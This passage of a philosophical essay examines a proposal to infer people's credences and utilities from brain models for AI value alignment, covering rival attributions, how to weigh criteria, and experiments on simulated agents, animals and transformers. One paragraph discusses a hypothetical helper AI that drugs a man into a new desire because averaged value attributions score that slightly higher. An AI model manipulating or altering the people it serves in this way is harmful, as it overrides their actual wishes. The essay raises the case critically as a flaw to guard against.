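With *b* = 9, a register at 1 means a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.8. For this to be a sensible response to evidence, the creature must also think that the rich site has food on 90% of visits and the poor one on 10%. The creature still goes left whenever *n* is at least 0, its credences are coherent, and it always picks the site it thinks is better. The program also has the same length, since only some of its digits change.

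A third site with known odds would separate these readings. With the register at 1, the creature gives going left a 68% chance of food if *b* is 4 and an 82% chance if *b* is 9. It would therefore prefer a site known to have food on 75% of visits if *b* is 4, but not if *b* is 9. If a brain can represent such an offer, its causal model already includes how it would respond. The foraging creature can't represent a third option, so there is no fact about what it would do. Lewis could still choose 4 because an 80% rate fits what the creature has experienced, but Ku's requirements don't include fit with experience.

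Another rival survives every possible offer. Divide the creature's odds by 4 throughout, so that a register at 0 means a credence of 0.2 that the left site is rich, and make everything four times as valuable to the creature if the left site is rich. We can call this the lopsided reading. With the register at 0, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{left})=0.2\times0.8\times4+0.8\times0.2\times1=0.8$$

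$$EU(\text{right})=0.2\times0.2\times4+0.8\times0.8\times1=0.8$$

The sites tie on the lopsided reading, as they did on the ordinary one, where both had an expected utility of 0.5. At any register value, the lopsided reading multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor. Adding a third site with known odds wouldn't distinguish the readings, and neither would any bet on which site is rich, because the higher value of winning exactly offsets the lower credence. Evidence still multiplies the odds by 4, so the creature's updates are the same on both readings.

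In general, we can choose any positive number *λ*(*w*) for each way *w* the world might be, and replace credences *P* and utilities *U* with

$$P'(w)\propto\frac{P(w)}{\lambda(w)},\qquad U'(w,o)=\lambda(w)\,U(w,o)$$

All choices and all responses to evidence stay the same. Decision theorists call utilities like these state-dependent, because an outcome's value depends on the state of the world. They usually avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state.

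Ku's criteria can't exclude the lopsided reading. It passes the matching condition, its credences are coherent, its choices are rational, and it covers the same transitions as the ordinary one. Compression slightly favours it. On this reading, going right is worth 0.8 whichever site is rich, and so the program becomes

`p=o/(1+o); a=.2+3*p>=.8; o*=4**e`

with the map `o=4**n/4`. That is 32 bits shorter than the ordinary reading. Restricting ourselves to simple maps doesn't help either, since both readings make the log odds a linear function of *n*.

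People plausibly have state-dependent utilities, so we can't dismiss them as a mathematical trick. Suppose a man will pay up to 50 for insurance that pays him 1,000 if he falls ill. He may think he has a 5% chance of falling ill and value money equally whether ill or well. Or he may think the chance is about 1% and value money five times as much when ill, perhaps because he would need to hire a nurse.

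The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point about theorems that derive credences from preferences. We could measure the creature's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by replacing each credence *p* with 9*p* + 1, and adjust its choice rule to give the same choices. These numbers break the laws of probability, since the creature's confidence in the two sites adds up to 11. Ku's coherence requirement excludes them, but only because it restricts credences to probabilities from the start. The creature's choices do not show that it uses probabilities rather than another scale.

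### Setting an exchange rate

When the criteria favour different attributions, we need to know how to weigh the criteria against each other. Ku's posted outline gives no weights, and in a comment on *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku lists the aims without ranking them.

Giving one criterion absolute priority would not work. McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic system is perfectly rational under some interpretation, so if charity always came first, we would never attribute a mistake to such a system. Always putting compression first would lead us to say that the foraging creature has no beliefs.

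We could instead add the criteria together, for example by minimising

$$L+\mu D$$

where *L* is the length of an attribution in bits, *D* is the number of defects in the agent it describes, and *μ* is the number of bits that each defect is worth. On the reading without credences, the creature's liking for the left site changes for no reason in eight of its ten transitions. The reading with credences has no such defects but takes 248 more bits. It wins if each unexplained change of taste counts for more than 248 ÷ 8 = 31 bits.

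For a creature with 1,001 register values, the difference is still 248 bits, but there are 2,000 unexplained changes. The reading with credences scores better if each unexplained change counts for more than about an eighth of a bit. If we set *μ* at 10, we would attribute beliefs to the larger creature and not to the smaller one, although they follow the same rule. If we instead counted the *share* of transitions that are defective, the size of the register would make no difference. Ku's list doesn't specify whether to use the number or the share.

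Another problem with measuring irrationality by lost utility is that the unit of utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of a creature's utilities by 100, it appears to lose 100 times as much from the same mistake. We would first have to put the loss on a common scale, for instance by dividing it by the difference in utility between the best and worst possible results.

We could also adjust the weights until the procedure's results matched people's judgements in clear cases, such as the boy who gives the wrong change for lemonade, and then apply the same weights elsewhere. This would at least open the choice of weights to criticism. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values vary with the order of the questions, so the weights might depend on how we asked. It would be safer to report the range of weights for which an attribution comes out best,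 since one that does so under any plausible weights deserves more trust than one that does so only when *μ* is 31.

### What to do about a tie

One response is to accept that no further fact decides between the rival attributions. Quine argued that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that nothing else would make one of them right. Davidson compared this kind of indeterminacy to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts. Dennett was also content to let the observer choose between rival attributions.

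The comparison with temperature works for the unit and the zero of a utility function. It also works for the lopsided reading, but only if we keep that reading's credences and utilities together. Suppose a helper can give the creature either one portion of food if the left site is rich, or two portions if the right site is rich. With its register at 0, the creature would choose the second option on both readings. The helper thinks the two sites are equally likely to be the rich one. If the helper combines that belief with the lopsided utilities, the first option is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the second is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the helper picks the option that the creature would reject.

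Ku's proposal separates utilities from credences in the same way, because the AI would adopt people's utility functions but presumably act on its own beliefs. Ku therefore can't treat the lopsided reading as just a change of notation.

Lewis expected a tie between two perfect attributions to mean that a constraint was missing. The obvious candidate here is that food should be worth the same whichever site is rich. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what is reasonable to want or what counts as rational, and observation cannot establish them. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Ku's charity is also a normative assumption. But even good assumptions have exceptions. Requiring money to be worth the same in sickness and in health would give the wrong result for the man who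 expects to need a nurse.

Labeling parts of the brain would also break some ties. If we decided that a group of cells stores the value of food, and that its activity doesn't depend on which site is rich, the lopsided reading would be wrong. But we would have to justify the label, because a supporter of the lopsided reading could say that the cells store what food is worth if the right site is rich, and that the brain leaves the factor of 4 implicit.

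De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests using what we already know about a person's other beliefs and values to choose between rival attributions. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. We can also infer values from other values. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would lower her risk of flu from 10% to 2%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. The vaccine should then be worth 0.08 × 50 = 4 to her, even if we have never seen her choose one.

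This counts against saying that Miriam wants vaccinations for their own sake, since one basic value explains many of her choices. It doesn't help us reject the lopsided reading, which multiplies all values by the same factor and so preserves the relations between them. The method also has to start from some belief or value we already attribute. If our only evidence that Ben hates anchovies is that he has always avoided them, that evidence is ambiguous in the same way as his choice of can.

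Another option is to keep every attribution and weight it by its probability. The value of an outcome *x* to the person is then

$$V(x)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the utility function in attribution *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of that attribution. Caspar Oesterheld has used Bayesian inference in this spirit to make preference utilitarianism precise, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. The utility functions need a common scale before we add them, or whichever one uses the largest numbers will dominate.

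If two attributions fit the evidence equally well, their relative weights depend only on how probable we thought they were beforehand. Suppose we give a probability of *w* to the creature wanting food and 1 − *w* to it wanting the exact opposite. The sum is

$$wR-(1-w)R=(2w-1)R$$

At *w* = 0.5, nothing has any value and the helper has no guidance. At any higher *w*, the helper does exactly what it would do if it were sure that the creature wanted food, so a slight preference for charity is enough to settle this case.

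Averaging is riskier when a helper can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that could, for example, drug a man into pursuing something new. The helper assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the man's real goal is whatever he pursues once drugged. Suppose he would satisfy 60% of his present desires with or without the drug, but could satisfy the new desire completely. Drugging him then has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604, slightly more than the 0.6 from leaving him alone. Ku's procedure guards against this because it starts from the man's brain as it is and would discount the new desire as a distortion. An average over attributions needs a similar rule.

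## Trials on simulated brains, animals and artificial networks

Nobody has run Ku's full procedure on a brain, not even a worm's. But several research groups have run parts of it on simulated brains, the choices of animals and people, and artificial neural networks.

### Inferring beliefs by assuming rationality

Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, came closest to the whole procedure. They inferred an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour by assuming that it was rational, a step they call inverse rational control, and then looked for those beliefs in its neural activity. Both the behaviour and the neural activity came from simulated agents. The "brain" was an artificial neural network trained to forage, according to HealthExec's *Sophisticated neural network simulates rational thought processes*. The task required it to gather evidence, remember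 its progress and plan its next moves.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes an earlier version of the method. Its simulated agent moves between two food boxes with a resting place halfway. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the agent has to press a button to find out whether there is any. Each box also shows one of five colours as an unreliable clue, with redder colours more likely when there is food. The agent gains 1 for food and 0.2 for waiting at the resting place. It loses 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.4 for walking from one box to the other.

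The agent knows how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. In one box, food appears with a probability of 0.15 per step when the box is empty, and disappears with a probability of 0.05 when it is full. The agent assumes 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose it has just emptied this box and can't see the colours. If *α* is the probability of food appearing and *β* the probability of it disappearing, the credence that food has returned after *t* steps should be

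$$b_t=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\left[1-(1-\alpha-\beta)^t\right]$$

After two steps, the agent's credence is 0.34 when it should be 0.27, so it will tend to come back too soon. After ten steps, its credence is 0.65, slightly below the correct 0.67.

An observer sees only what the agent does and what it senses. The 2018 method looks for the assumptions and costs that make the agent's actions most probable. For any set of them, it calculates *Q*(*b*, *a*), the future reward that an agent with credences *b* would expect from action *a*. It then supposes that the agent chooses with probability

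$$P(a\mid b)\propto e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}$$

where a larger *τ* means more mistakes. If *τ* is 0.1 and one action is worth 0.2 more than another, the agent picks it about seven times as often.

The computer starts with a guess, works out what credences the agent would probably have had at each step, adjusts the guess to fit the actions better, and repeats. It may get stuck on a guess that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The method also rounds credences to a limited number of levels, such as five for the foraging creature. Wu and colleagues doubt that an animal could tell 70% confidence from 80% anyway.

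The method recovered the simulated agent's assumptions and rewards. In the interview *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), Xaq Pitkow described the method's last step as asking "which one best matches what the animal did".

Inverse rational control assumes charity, so it can't test that assumption. The simulated agent did choose in the way the method supposes, and only the parameter values were unknown. The method fixes the planner in advance, which excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's rival planners, and it defines food as worth 1 in either box, which excludes the lopsided reading. A real monkey might avoid a box because another monkey once bit it there. This version of the method can't represent that fear, and would probably infer that the monkey thinks the box is usually empty.

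The neural part of the 2020 work resembles Ku's matching condition. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow says the team can compare how thoughts change in the model with how the brain's representations of them change. If the two "run parallel to each other", the model has probably captured the computation. In Ku's terms, we translate the network's activity into credences, update them by the model's rule, and check whether the result matches a translation of the network's next activity. The team found neural computations consistent with the rational model. But the recordings cover only states that the network happens to enter during foraging, while Ku's condition also covers states that only an experimenter could produce.

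### From simulated agents to monkeys

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the behavioural part of the method to tasks in which states and actions vary continuously, but again tests it on a simulated agent and leaves tests on real behaviour for later.

Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey that moved among three food boxes with unreliable colour cues. They assumed the monkey had already learned the correct probabilities, rather than inferring its assumptions about the boxes, and calculated what it should believe at each moment from what it did and saw.

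The calculated credences behaved much like a set of timers whose speeds depended on how good each box was. About five numbers could summarise them, and two or three gave a reasonable approximation. If the monkey has the beliefs that Alefantis and colleagues calculated, a short description of those beliefs may therefore exist.

Alefantis and colleagues also looked for changes in the monkey's policy. They first tested their algorithm on a simulated animal that alternated between behaving like the monkey and wandering at random, and the algorithm correctly separated the two. On the real data they allowed three policies, and the algorithm divided the monkey's behaviour among all three. Allowing more policies makes it easier to fit any behaviour, just as allowing changes of goal made it easier to describe Orseau and colleagues' triangle as an agent. They had not yet compared different numbers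 of policies or looked for signs of the policies in the monkey's brain.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with real neural activity. The model is a network that learns which computations are worth carrying out, given that thinking uses limited resources, as resource rationality requires. In simple choices, the network approximated the algorithms and representations of optimal models written as explicit rules. It also reproduced neural dynamics that researchers had observed in macaques' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes.

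This is evidence both for a limited form of charity and for a causal match. But it depends on the rules resembling the network and the network resembling the monkeys' neurons. Both resemblances may be inexact, and small mismatches in each could add up to a large one between the rules and the brain.

It is also possible to look for a goal in neural activity without going through behaviour. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* treats a network's changing activity like the actions of an agent. For activity *σ* and stimulus *x*, it assumes that the network maximises the average of

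$$r(\sigma,x)-\lambda\,c(\sigma,x)$$

where *c* is the cost of encoding information, *λ* says how much that cost matters, and *r* is the reward function to infer. In a sensory circuit, *r* can reveal which features of the stimulus the neurons encode. But assuming a different cost could give a different *r*, and the goal belongs to a group of neurons. A circuit in the eye may work as if it were maximising information about edges, though its owner has no interest in edges.

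### Small algorithms that predict choices

Ku prefers an algorithm that compresses the brain's transition function. The most similar experiments search for small algorithms that predict an animal's behaviour, without assuming that the animal is rational.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks to eight datasets from six learning tasks. A recurrent network carries some of its activity over from one step to the next, so it can learn from past choices. In the simplest task, an animal repeatedly picks one of two options, and the better option changes from time to time without warning. Two monkeys made 15,500 choices between options that gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time. Ten mice made 67,009 choices in a similar task. Both tasks were almost the same as the foraging creature's, except that the rich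 site could move.

Ji-An and colleagues compared how well the networks and more than 30 hand-made models predicted choices that had not been used to fit them. Some of the hand-made models were reinforcement-learning models, most of which keep a running value for each option, similar to how much someone likes it at the time. Others were Bayesian models, which keep a credence about which option is better. A network with one unit predicted choices better than every hand-made model that tracked one changing quantity, a network with two units did better than every model that tracked two, and so on.

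Networks with two units were enough to predict the choices of the monkeys, and of four rats in a harder task where each option usually, but not always, led to the same place. Predicting the choices of seventeen mice in the hardest task took four units. Larger networks predicted no better. The small networks also predicted the animals' choices better than ideal Bayesian observers did, which means the animals were not ideal Bayesian observers.

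The networks carry few quantities from one choice to the next, but they have many adjustable settings. A network with two units has about 80, while the hand-made models have between 2 and 10. A common rule of thumb adds half of log₂ *N* bits to the length of a description for each setting fitted to *N* choices, or about 6.5 bits per setting for the average monkey's 7,750 choices. An extra 70 settings would then add about 450 bits, so the network would have to save about 0.06 bits per choice to be the shorter description.

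Ji-An and colleagues consider standard penalties of this kind unsuitable here, so they tested predictions on unseen choices. They call some of the improvements numerically modest. Their results are good evidence that an animal's choices depend on only a few summaries of its past, but not that the network is the shortest description of those choices.

The small networks are most useful for suggesting what strategy an animal uses. When a network has a single unit, we can plot how strongly it prefers one option and how each outcome changes that preference. The Bayesian model treats an unrewarded choice of one option exactly like a reward for the other, as the foraging creature's register does. In the network fitted to one of the monkeys, an unrewarded choice instead moved the preference towards indifference, and an unexpected reward changed it a great deal. Both effects are typical of reinforcement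 learning. This monkey's behaviour alone therefore favours a reading based on liking over one based on credence. A similar analysis could not help with the foraging creature, because both readings of it imply the same changes.

Other patterns were new. In a network with two units, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in the usual models it fades to zero. Adding this drift to a hand-made model brought its predictions close to the network's, even though the model had far fewer settings.

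In the harder task, some animals became indifferent between the options after one led to the unusual place and they found a reward there. No standard model predicts this. Although it looks like a failure to learn, the animals that showed it most strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62). This makes it difficult to judge how rational the animals were, because an interpreter who counted the indifference as a defect might be penalising the attribution for something that helped.

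Fitting a network to one person is harder, because each participant made only 150 to 200 choices. Ji-An and colleagues used data from three tasks, with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants. They trained a large network on many people's choices, then used it to train a small network for each person. Networks with 5 to 20 units did best, though those with 2 to 4 beat hand-made models with the same number of changing quantities. They thus interpreted each person partly through other people's choices. Lewis came to think interpretation had to work this way, whereas in Ku's procedure each brain is interpreted separately.

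In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for programs instead of networks. They adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. Using data from three species on a well-studied reward-learning task, they found programs that outperformed the best existing hand-made models for each species.

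A program is easier to read than a network's settings, and we could measure its length as we did for the foraging creature. The search in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) instead evolves programs to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible. That work also adds checks of the kind that human researchers usually carry out. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents another automated search, DataDIVER. In any such search, a language model may name a variable `belief`, but the name is no evidence that the variable plays the role of a belief in the animal.

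Fitting models to choices does not check what happens inside the brain. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that their networks may later yield predictions about neural activity, and Castro and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses. Both studies compress a policy, whereas Ku wants to compress a transition function. Ji-An and colleagues also fitted their networks to simulated agents that followed known rules. The networks predicted the agents' choices as well as the true rules did and needed the same number of changing quantities. This shows that the method can recover an agent's strategy, but not that it can recover the mechanism behind it.

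### Beliefs in the activity of trained networks

Researchers can read and change every connection in an artificial network, so they have a complete causal model of it, which nobody has for a brain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this access to look for credences in small transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

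Each transformer was trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from a random process with hidden states. One simple process of this kind produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss, and repeats. The hidden state is the position in this cycle. Before seeing any symbols, an ideal predictor gives each position a credence of 1/3, which makes 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. After a 0 and then a 1, the coin toss must come next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely, but the symbol after the toss is now certain to be 0. A predictor that stored only its forecast for the next symbol would lose this information.

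In general, an ideal predictor with credences *η* updates them after seeing symbol *x* by

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the table *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> gives the probability of producing *x* while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new credences add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem for hidden states that can change.

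The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The ideal credences, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues took the 64 numbers that describe the transformer's activity just before it predicts, and fitted a linear map from them to the three ideal credences. The map's outputs closely reproduced the fractal.

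A flexible enough map could produce a fractal from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the credences among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also appeared only gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone. Requiring a linear map gives some protection against the non-linear representation dilemma, in which a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

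Another experiment used a process that produces two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An ideal predictor of this process moves among 36 different sets of credences, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues could not find the credences in any single layer of the transformer, but found them by combining all the layers. Distances between the ideal credences accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31%. The transformer therefore represented distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

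Together, these experiments only partly test isomorphism. They show that the network's activity carries the right credences after each sequence, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test directly whether the network performs Bayesian updating. A transformer can look back over the whole sequence at every step, so it might work out its credences afresh each time, like the mechanical forager that kept a list of everything it had ever found. A better test would be to change the activity to represent different credences and check whether the later predictions changed to match.

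Neuroscientists use four properties to judge whether neural activity represents something: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality (Pohl et al., 2026). The linear map shows that the transformer's activity is sensitive to the right credences. To show functionality, researchers would also need evidence that the network uses those credences.

Recurrent networks can't look back at the sequence, so they have to hold anything they remember in their present activity, as the foraging creature does in its register. Shai and colleagues cite work in which Keenan Pepper found the same arrangement of credences in these networks.

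Ji-An and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned to collect rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier research had taken its choices as evidence of reinforcement learning that uses a model of the task. When Ji-An and colleagues plotted its preferences, they found that it behaved more like a Bayesian reasoner, though not exactly like one. In the Bayesian model, the present credence and the latest outcome fully determine the next credence, but the network's next preference also depended slightly on what had happened earlier. A map that gave the same credence to all states with the same preference would therefore fail Ku's condition, though only by a little.

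*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes a recurrent network that learned to estimate future reward directly from its observations. Although the network was not trained to form beliefs, its activity came to encode information about the ideal credences, but only if it had enough capacity. Whether an interpreter finds beliefs in a system may therefore depend on the system's size as well as its task.

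The work on transformers supports only limited conclusions about Ku's procedure. A linear map can miss beliefs, since one hand-built transformer predicts the process with the two bits perfectly without representing the credences linearly. The processes also had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas language models use more than 50,000 symbols.

It is also unclear what the credences are about. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent the smallest one. This resembles Ku's use of compression to decide whether a creature has beliefs about hidden causes. But the smallest process may not be the one that produced the data, just as the simplest explanation of a flash may not mention the rain that watered the plant.

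These transformers also only predict, so the experiments can't reveal any utilities. The lopsided reading relied on moving a factor of 4 from credences to utilities. If we know what process produced the data, we can reject credences that are wrong by a factor of 4, but we have no record of what an animal's brain ought to believe.

### A microprocessor as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether popular methods of analysing neural data would reveal how a classic microprocessor processes information. They chose a microprocessor because engineers can already explain it at every level and any experiment on it is possible. The methods found patterns in the data but did not produce a meaningful account of how the chip works.

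In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were essential to only one game. But a transistor carries out a tiny step of logic that isn't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to conclude that these transistors were specialised for the game that needed them.

The foraging creature could mislead us in the same way. Suppose its register consists of four switches, and three get stuck off. The register can then only be −2 or −1, so the creature always goes right. Someone who studied only the damage might call the three switches a centre for going left, when each just records one piece of evidence.

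Jonas and Kording did not test any of Ku's criteria, but their result is relevant to the idea that a complete causal model is the main thing we lack. They had such a model, and the standard methods still failed to find the algorithm. Ku's procedure doesn't rely on those methods, since it assumes enough computing power to check every candidate algorithm. A chip would still be a useful test of an approximate version, because we could compare the selected algorithm with the program the chip was running.

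We could start by testing Ku's procedure on a chip running a spreadsheet, which few people would say has beliefs or desires. The procedure considers only decision algorithms and selects the one that best satisfies the requirements, so it would attribute credences and utilities to the spreadsheet unless we added a minimum score.
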